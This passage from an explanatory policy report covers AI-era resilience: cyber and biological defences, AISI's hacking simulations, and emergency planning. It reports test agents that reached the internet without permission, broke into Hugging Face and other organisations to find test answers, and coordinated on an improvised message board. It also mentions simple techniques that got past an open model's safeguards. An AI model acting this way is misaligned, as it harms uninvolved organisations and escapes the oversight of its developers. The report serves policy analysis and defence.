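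Past retraining programmes could also rely on other employers needing people, which future ones may not be able to do. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI automates much office work quickly, comparable new jobs may not appear soon enough for retraining to help. Displaced workers would then need an income for much longer than ordinary unemployment insurance lasts, and a ministry would have to arrange the law and funding for that before it knew whether they would be needed.

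## What can defensive investment achieve?

A ministry can adjust its help for workers as jobs change, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease leaves much less time to respond, so protection has to be in place beforehand. Defensive investment pays for that protection without restricting AI itself, which appeals both to people who want AI to advance quickly and to people who fear it.

### The idea and its sources

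Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, argued for defensive technology in a late 2023 essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed that technology has mostly been good for people but argued that they should choose which technologies to speed up. He favoured those that make defending easier than attacking, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and called this approach "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism.

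*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five events: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policies are meant to change which capabilities developers create or who can get them. Adaptation means reducing the damage from capabilities that have already spread.

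Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can hide its staff's contact details to make the criminals' work harder, train staff to recognise such emails, and restrict sensitive files to very few people. If the criminals still get in, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful to a buyer.

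Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important because access to AI gets harder to control as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

The policy researcher Helen Toner builds on the same trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to stop anyone from getting AI that can help a novice attack a power grid, it must watch smaller and smaller computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil.

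She would instead make the most of the adaptation window, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", because during that time people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen the window by temporarily delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting it earlier.

### Four stages of defence

A defence can prevent an attack, detect it, absorb it or help people recover from it. The table gives examples, most of them from Bengio and colleagues.

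| | Cyberattack | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Extra login checks, fixing software flaws | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Detect | Software that flags unusual network activity | Testing sewage and travellers |
| Absorb | Isolating infected systems, running on backup equipment | Quarantine, respirators, clean indoor air |
| Recover | Restoring data from offline copies | Stockpiled vaccines and medicines |

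Preventing attacks, detecting them and limiting their damage have effects that multiply. Suppose attackers try to break into a country's hospitals 1,000 times a year. They get in 10% of the time, staff fail to notice half of those intrusions, and each unnoticed one costs €4 million. The annual loss is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × €4 million = €200 million. Halving the success rate, the share that goes unnoticed or the cost of each unnoticed intrusion halves the loss, and halving all three reduces it to €25 million. But if AI also lets attackers try ten times as often, the loss rises to €250 million, more than before the improvements.

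This calculation is too optimistic if one mistake defeats several stages. An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to turn off the monitoring and delete the backups, so some copies need to be kept offline. Recovery can also depend on other organisations. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

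Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures work against harm from AI. Many are at an early stage, others have not been systematically evaluated, and efforts are uneven across countries and types of risk. Most of the evidence comes from older threats, and the best recent tests are in cybersecurity.

### An AI breaks into Zero Energy

In April 2026, a model became the first to complete the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute (AISI) then built harder simulations. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing and building the hardest, called Zero Energy, which follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in.

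AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy simulation without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The medians for GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, were 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

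The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. No security team was watching the network. A real team might notice an intruder within 15 hours, so the result is much stronger evidence about prevention than about detection or recovery. A company that has spent nearly all of its security budget on keeping intruders out should probably move some of that money to detection and recovery.

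### Six months to patch

Criminals cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI did, but they may soon have something similar. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) finds that the best open-weight model scores about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra will appear in May or June 2027.

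Suppose organisations need nine months to fix the flaws that a new model can find. If they start when the closed model appears, they finish two to three months after attackers get an equivalent. Other estimates of the gap are less comfortable. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On general ability the gap is only 93 days, as Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

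An organisation that finishes fixing its systems late is still far better off than one that starts late. If organisations fix systems at a steady rate, the total time that systems spend exposed to attackers rises with the square of the shortfall.

| Head start | Months short | Exposure, compared with no head start |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 2.5 | 8% |
| 5 months | 4 | 20% |
| 3.5 months | 5.5 | 37% |
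| None | 9 | 100% |

The third row roughly describes a defender who gets access to the closed model three months late, as the EU did with Mythos. Its exposure is nearly five times that of a defender with immediate access. Even the 8% in the top row may understate the harm, because the last systems fixed are often hospital machines and industrial equipment that operators cannot easily switch off. Working faster helps as much as a longer head start. If organisations cut the nine months to six, they would finish before attackers had the tool.

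### Giving defenders the tool first

Anthropic deliberately gave selected defenders a head start in April through Project Glasswing, a limited release of its Mythos model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months of the announcement, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

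The figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition to build AI that secures important software, the teams' systems found 86% of the planted flaws and fixed 68%. Outside the competition, hospitals, banks and households also have to install the fixes.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the change to the code reveals the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

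### Is defence keeping pace?

Defenders have some advantages. They can see their own source code, they may get new AI models first, and once they fix a flaw everywhere, no attacker can use it again. Software companies have used these advantages this year. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

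Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. Attackers mostly have to solve technical problems, but defenders also have to persuade managers to pay, agree a time to shut systems down and make sure that automatic repairs do not break anything.

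Until early November, officials had seen a surge in fixes but no matching rise in attacks. Later that month, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it blamed partly on cheap, capable open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new.

If attackers are getting in through flaws that already have fixes, paying for AI to find more flaws will not stop them. Defenders would do more by spending on installing updates, replacing old equipment and disconnecting systems that do not need to be online. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result,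 the agency advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

### Biological defences

Biological defences take longer to build than software defences because people can't be protected with a software update. The window for building them may also have opened some time ago. In 2025, Toner judged that developers' tests already gave a clear forecast of AI that could help novices make known pathogens. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

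**DNA synthesis screening** is a form of prevention. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The non-profit SecureDNA provides its screening software free. In a 2023 test, a team led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work.

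Monitoring gives people more time to respond. From September 2021 to January 2022, an American programme tested arriving passengers at four airports for COVID. It detected one new variant, BA.2, seven days before anyone else in the country reported it, and another, BA.3, 43 days before. If infections double every 3.5 days, a week's warning lets a government act when there are a quarter as many cases. Sewage testing covers more people. As of 2025, the US national sewage testing system cost about $125 million a year, or less than 40 cents per person. Most sewage programmes test for known pathogens, though, and finding an unfamiliar one requires broader and more expensive genetic sequencing.

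**Protective equipment** works even if nobody has identified the pathogen. American regulators expect a properly fitted reusable respirator to cut the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales by 90%. At an assumed $30 each, respirators for 30 million essential workers would cost $900 million. Outside workplaces, results depend on whether people wear the equipment. In a large trial in Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) raised mask-wearing in villages from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID infections fell by about 9%. The villagers wore cloth and surgical masks, which protect less than respirators.

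Clean indoor air requires much less of the public. A homemade air cleaner built from a fan and four or five filters costs about $60 in materials, and researchers have found that it cleans at least 600 cubic feet of air a minute. In an 8,000-cubic-foot classroom, that is 4.5 extra air changes an hour. If the room's ventilation already provides two, the concentration of airborne virus falls by about 70% (1 − 2/6.5).

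Cleaning the air in a room reduces infections by less than it reduces airborne microbes, because people also catch diseases at close range and in other rooms. Far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill airborne microbes, removed 98% of the bacteria in a room-sized laboratory test in 2022. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet light in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. A government that bought lamps because of the laboratory result could greatly overestimate how many infections they would prevent.

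Filters and respirators also work against influenza and the next natural pandemic, so a health ministry can justify some of the cost without forecasting what AI will do.

### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, who earlier modeled the tradeoff between growth and the risk of extinction, compares the risk from AI with the risk from COVID. In 2020, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death from COVID. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

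Jones's basic calculation uses the value Americans place on avoiding small risks of death, which implies about $10 million per life saved. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years and spending could remove it completely, people should be willing to pay 5–10% of their income each year. Spending will probably remove only part of the risk, so the full model includes diminishing returns. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

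In a simplified model, suppose that spending can remove at most half of the risk over the next decade, and that each 1% of GDP spent every year halves the removable risk that remains. Suppose also that a life is worth 116 years of GDP per head ($10 million divided by $86,000). Spending is then optimal when one more dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety.

| Risk over ten years | Annual spending that halves the removable risk | Best annual spending |
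|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1% | 1% of GDP | 2.0% of GDP |
| 10% | 1% of GDP | 5.3% of GDP |
| 1% | 5% of GDP | Nothing |

If the risk is ten times as high, the best amount to spend rises by a factor of less than three, but a programme that is a fifth as effective is not worth funding. Nobody has measured how effective most defences are. Before a government spends anything like 2% of GDP, it should pay for trials such as the one in Australian care homes, which cost very little by comparison.

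Actual spending is far below Jones's figure of one percent of American GDP, or about $300 billion a year. Bengio and colleagues list a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, which also covers other causes and equals about a month of spending at that rate. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, Microsoft and OpenAI have a $2 million resilience fund, and AISI planned up to £4 million in seed grants. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate project has pledges of $500 billion for data centres over four years.

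These totals exaggerate the gap somewhat because they leave out ordinary spending on cybersecurity and public health, which is large and protects against some of the same attacks. Jones's figure also covers everything that reduces existential risk, including alignment research, so filters and software updates would account for only part of it. Climate policy offers a rough comparison for how to divide the money. The OECD estimated in 2023 that 27% of climate finance went to adaptation.

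### Can resilience replace limits on access?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for relying on resilience. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, like electricity, and they think restricting access to it would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. They also doubt that a model can reliably prevent its own misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a mail provider that sees thousands of copies arrive from a suspicious address has a better chance.

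A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also published on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, accepts that people may misuse AI but argues that extraordinary government action needs strong justification. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical material that inspectors can track.

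Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the opposite view. According to Toner, they want governments to track advanced chips, companies to lock down dangerous models, and developers to build in safeguards, because one successful attack could kill millions. The kind of recovery that restores a hospital's records after a cyberattack cannot reverse deaths from an engineered disease.

Events this year support parts of both positions. GLM-5.3 appeared despite American efforts to keep dangerous models away from attackers, as one would expect from Toner's argument. But Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic withheld Mythos from everyone else, and publishing the model in April would have left no adaptation window. Resilience therefore depends on some limits on access, at least for a few months.

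Toner accepts this. She supports short delays and objects mainly to a permanent regime, which she thinks would be invasive and ineffective. She also warns that if several new threats arrive within a few years, resilience may not be enough. Buterin has gone further since his first essay, suggesting in January 2025 that governments develop the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

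Nathan Lambert, who researches and advocates open models, reconsidered their cyber risks after a series of serious software flaws came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he writes that the risks have begun to materialise. He sees the strain on emergency cyber teams as a sign that the system is working, and expects the number of newly discovered flaws to level off eventually, though not soon. If he is right, delays are most needed now, while old software still contains flaws that AI can easily find.

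### Who pays for shared protection?

Much of the benefit of a defence goes to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a software company could spend €1 million to remove a weakness. This would save the company €400,000 in expected losses and its customers €2 million. Society would gain €1.4 million, but the company would lose €600,000, so it has no financial reason to do the work. AI developers face a similar problem, because they bear only part of the harm their models may cause.

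Governments can change this calculation by subsidising repairs or by making companies legally liable for losses. A tax credit of €700,000 would make the repair worthwhile for the company, and so would liability for a third of its customers' losses. Liability costs taxpayers less, but it fails if the company cannot afford the damages or if nobody can prove which weakness the attacker used. It also works poorly for free software maintained by volunteers. A volunteer can receive hundreds of AI-generated reports of flaws in a week, and making that person liable would probably end the project. A government or the companies that use the software would have to pay for those repairs.

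Screening DNA orders takes staff time and occasionally delays a legitimate order, so a careful supplier may lose customers to a careless one, and an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Subsidies cannot fully solve this because a company may refuse them. Requiring all suppliers to screen their orders would solve it, but this would restrict DNA suppliers, even though it would not restrict AI.

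## How far should institutions plan for unlikely emergencies?

Screening and patching make attacks less likely to succeed, but some will get through, and officials may then have hours to make decisions that normally take months. Edge-case planning means making as many of those decisions as possible in advance. Planners choose a scenario, decide who is authorized to do what, rehearse the response, record what went wrong and revise the plan. They can't do this for every emergency, so they also have to decide where to stop.

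### Choosing the scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five ways AI could develop. Its method dates from the 2023 edition, for which officials picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, making 32 combinations. They removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new edition adds a sixth uncertainty, how many workers AI displaces, which doubles the possible combinations to 64.

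The scenarios run from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The officials give no likelihoods and assume that the British government does not intervene. A ministry can therefore use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in very different futures, but not to work out how much an emergency plan is worth. The scenarios also describe conditions in 2030 rather than specific emergencies, so planners have to devise those themselves.

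Britain's national risk register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each sudden risk, then scores its likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition treated AI mainly as a long-running problem, like climate change, so it included no AI emergency for planners to rehearse. Chinese authorities now class AI incidents with epidemics and natural disasters as possible sources of catastrophe, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but their preparations remain underdeveloped.

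### A plan for an escaped agent

Suppose an AI agent gets out of a developer's test and spreads across the networks of several companies. A first plan might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the test | The developer's engineer on call | 30 minutes after an alert |
| Warn companies whose systems the agent has entered | The developer's head of security | 4 hours |
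| Disconnect a hospital or power network | Its operator, or a minister if the operator refuses | 6 hours |
| Inform other states | The national cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |

A rehearsal might show that pausing the test does not stop copies of the agent on other companies' machines. It might also show that the minister has no legal power to disconnect a private network, or that the agency stored its list of foreign contacts on a server that responders have just disconnected. The planners assign a named person to fix each failure, then repeat the exercise to check whether the repairs work.

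A government's emergency authority over an AI developer is enough only while the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off two models for every customer. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, so in an emergency involving one, a government needs powers over the networks where it runs.

### What officials could not do

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

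Much of the discussion stalled because the players did not know who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if an AI agent was acting alone, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. They also did not know which systems they could shut down separately or which infrastructure to unplug first. They found some "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

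European officials had similar trouble in exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, criminals exploited a model that the players' own government had funded. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They relied on the developer's account of the model because they had no independent way to assess it, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. Then an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and their influence over the first developer no longer solved the problem.

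These exercises reveal gaps but are weak evidence of how well a trained team would do, because RAND designs them for people who have not prepared. An earlier exercise, in 2024, had a more modest result. The US cybersecurity agency spent four hours on a simulated AI attack with companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and learned whom to call at each company, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

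Researchers had pointed out gaps in emergency planning well before a real case occurred. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment might fail if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Gruetzemacher (May 2026) still found very little work on what to do after an AI system escapes human control.

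### The escapes of 2026

Two months later, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents that had no permission to use the internet reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation entirely by themselves.

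OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the system and testing resumed, but the people leading the repair did not know about the message board.

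The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Three days later, an alarm at OpenAI led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of the records of 141,006 of the company's own test runs found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the search began, found all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations three days after that. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Meta later disclosed that its models had also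 hacked real systems during testing.

The scenario for RAND's American players began with 26 deaths, so they knew immediately that they faced an emergency. In the real cases, noticing the emergency was the hardest part, and a plan that begins with a visible disaster would not have helped until it was too late. The exercises were right that attribution would be difficult. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and suspected a leading AI developer, but could not identify the model.

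Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who the attacker was, which supports planning steps that do not depend on the attacker's identity. Covino and colleagues add that safeguards on the leading commercial models hindered its defence. Institutions could prepare for this by arranging access for defenders beforehand.

OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but only if OpenAI had classed that day's alert as most severe. The company also says that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it did not use such monitoring on these tests, and by August it knew what to look for.

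### Who had to be told?

American law probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone in government, because the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois are narrow. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of the four kinds of incident these laws cover involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which is hard to establish before an investigation. Even when an incident must be reported, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

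No federal law fills the gap. The White House's new framework for advanced models has no process for public incident reports, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials showed companies the final text in August but did not let them copy it, so they are working largely from memory.

State attorneys general have used their general powers instead. Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked it to preserve documents.

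The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the Commission was still asking the two companies whether their agents had hit any organisations in the EU. The Commission is assessing their replies, and its decision on formal investigations could be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks, even though the AI Act exempts research.

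Governments could agree now on how to inform one another. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act already lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries if they first sign an agreement to protect it.

### Plans that mostly reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke distrusts plans for disasters that nobody has experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he examined official plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills and concluded that they had no chance of working. He called them "fantasy documents" and argued that organisations wrote them largely to persuade the public, and themselves, that they were in control.

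The idea grew out of a research trip to Valdez, the Alaskan town where an oil pipeline ends. As he recalls in an essay for the University of Chicago Press, the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The pipeline's operator did have a spill plan, in which it promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground nearby in 1989, the first barge took roughly 14 hours to arrive. BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, written before its 2010 disaster there, listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live in the Gulf.

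Clarke's criticism applies to AI companies too. OpenAI describes its new rules as improvements to an existing response plan, so the plan it already had evidently did not get the test stopped in June. A plan can even do harm if it leads a company to believe that a dangerous test is safe to run.

Clarke's argument is strongest against untried plans, and planners can check whether each step of a plan has been done before. Companies have switched off models, disconnected networks and restored data from backups, so a plan that relies on those steps has some experience behind it. But nobody has traced and removed thousands of copies of a capable AI agent from other people's computers. A plan that promises to do so within 48 hours deserves to be called a "fantasy document", Clarke's term for the oil companies' plans.

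### Do response skills carry over?

Supporters of planning reply that much of the work is the same in any emergency. Somebody has to take charge, call in staff, find out what has happened and keep essential services running. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to AI, drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what form a threat will take.

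The evidence that rehearsing for emergencies helps is encouraging but limited. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The city's hospitals had rehearsed for mass casualties, but doctors were also already at the finish line and several major trauma centres were nearby. A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that health emergency exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence, but few studies had tested whether people then responded better to a real emergency. Clarke warns about gaining confidence without performing better.

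If general skills carry over between emergencies, an institution can plan for far fewer scenarios. Suppose a plan for one scenario costs €400,000, split equally between general steps and steps that only this scenario needs. Each half would save €5 million if used. The scenario has a 2% chance of happening, but there is a 30% chance of some emergency in which the general steps would help.

- General steps: 0.3 × €5 million = €1.5 million, for €200,000.
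- Specific steps: 0.02 × €5 million = €100,000, for €200,000.

The institution should pay only for the general steps. If the specific steps would save €500 million, however, they would be worth €10 million, and skipping them would be a serious mistake. Detailed plans therefore make sense for a few very damaging scenarios that general skills cannot handle. An escaped AI agent may be one of them, because players in RAND's exercises wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, and an ordinary emergency team has none.

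Exercises take little staff time to run. A two-hour session for 16 officials takes 32 working hours. Someone also has to design the session and fix the problems it reveals, and the fixes take more resources than the design.

### Having a draft ready

International agreements are hard to rehearse, but governments can draft them in advance. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules on AI may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. OpenAI called the escapes in July a "warning shot" for the world, but no global agreement has followed.

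A large shock can push governments to act quickly, as the Chernobyl disaster did. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them respond. They could move that fast partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which governments had declined to make binding before the accident.

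A similar draft for AI could specify who must report an escaped agent, to whom and how quickly. Suppose the draft costs €3 million to write and keep up to date for ten years, there is a 20% chance of a crisis in that time, and having the draft raises the chance of agreement in a crisis by ten percentage points. It then pays for itself if the agreement is worth at least €3 million / (0.2 × 0.1) = €150 million, which is not much for rules covering dozens of countries.

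A crisis also helps people who have worse laws already drafted. The Patriot Act became US law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. An AI crisis could rush governments into adopting untested AI tools. Publishing a draft early gives critics time to find its faults, time they will not have once an emergency begins.

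## Do the costs of early adoption exceed the gains?

A government that first adopts AI during a crisis has little time to find out which tools work. Adopting early would give it more time, but it would then pay for mistakes, retraining and systems that may soon be out of date. Companies and schools face the same choice, and their experience gives some idea of the costs.

### The adoption gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is adopting AI too slowly. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the gap was growing. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies especially far behind.

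Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because its causes will persist. Agencies have few technical staff, slow purchasing rules, old computer systems and data that they cannot easily combine. Officials also gain little when an experiment succeeds and risk blame when it fails. Faster AI progress makes a fixed delay worse. An agency two years behind uses tools a quarter as capable as the best if AI's abilities double every year, and a sixteenth as capable if they double every six months.

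A government in that position could lose the ability to oversee AI. Regulators may need AI to follow what AI companies and their systems are doing, and a public body that evaluates models, like Britain's, cannot do this daily work for every regulator. A government with little expertise would also depend more on its suppliers, which could use that dependence to influence policy.

Vaintrob warns that slow adoption now makes hasty adoption more likely later. After a conspicuous failure or a sudden change in priorities, agencies might rush to adopt AI without enough testing or security. AI systems would probably be more capable by then, which would make mistakes more dangerous. Agencies would also have less bargaining power if only a few companies sold these systems.

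Suppose a benefits agency can adopt AI gradually for €40 million. If it doesn't, it will adopt AI only in a crisis, at a cost of €100 million including the damage from errors. Gradual adoption then costs less on average if the chance of a crisis is above 40%. If early use also saves €25 million, that threshold falls to 15%.

Vaintrob does not recommend adopting everything quickly, because adoption carries risks. People who control a government's AI systems could use them to access sensitive data or subvert democratic decisions. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and automate recklessly in response, and government demand could speed up the development of dangerous AI. She favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and organising data. She also wants teams of outside experts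 on standby, because she considers a late rush to adopt AI likely enough to plan for.

### What her critics dispute

Critics reply that a government that relies on AI will be reluctant to restrict it. Vaintrob suggests that Microsoft may already benefit from the government's dependence in ways that harm the country, and the critics see no reason why AI companies would behave differently. She answers that dependence is worse when a government has no expertise or only one supplier. This is a good argument for hiring experts and using several suppliers, but an agency could do both and still find it hard to give up a tool that thousands of its staff use every day.

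The critics also think that governments have the competence to regulate AI but lack the will. In 2024, California's legislature passed a competently written AI safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, and better software would not have prevented the veto. Vaintrob believes good regulation needs both will and competence, and that the government is not on course to have the competence.

Critics point out that her claim that gradual adoption is much safer than a rush rests on reasoning rather than evidence. Some of the worst public failures did not begin in a crisis. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for money that many did not owe, and it continued for years. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checking and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.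 Both systems were much simpler than today's AI. A slow start gives an agency time to find errors, but this helps only if somebody looks for them and has the authority to stop the system.

### Many pilots, few safeguards

US federal agencies have adopted AI quickly since Vaintrob wrote. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up from 710 in 2023. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies five. The Defense Department does not have to report its uses, so this growth is in the civilian agencies that worried Vaintrob.

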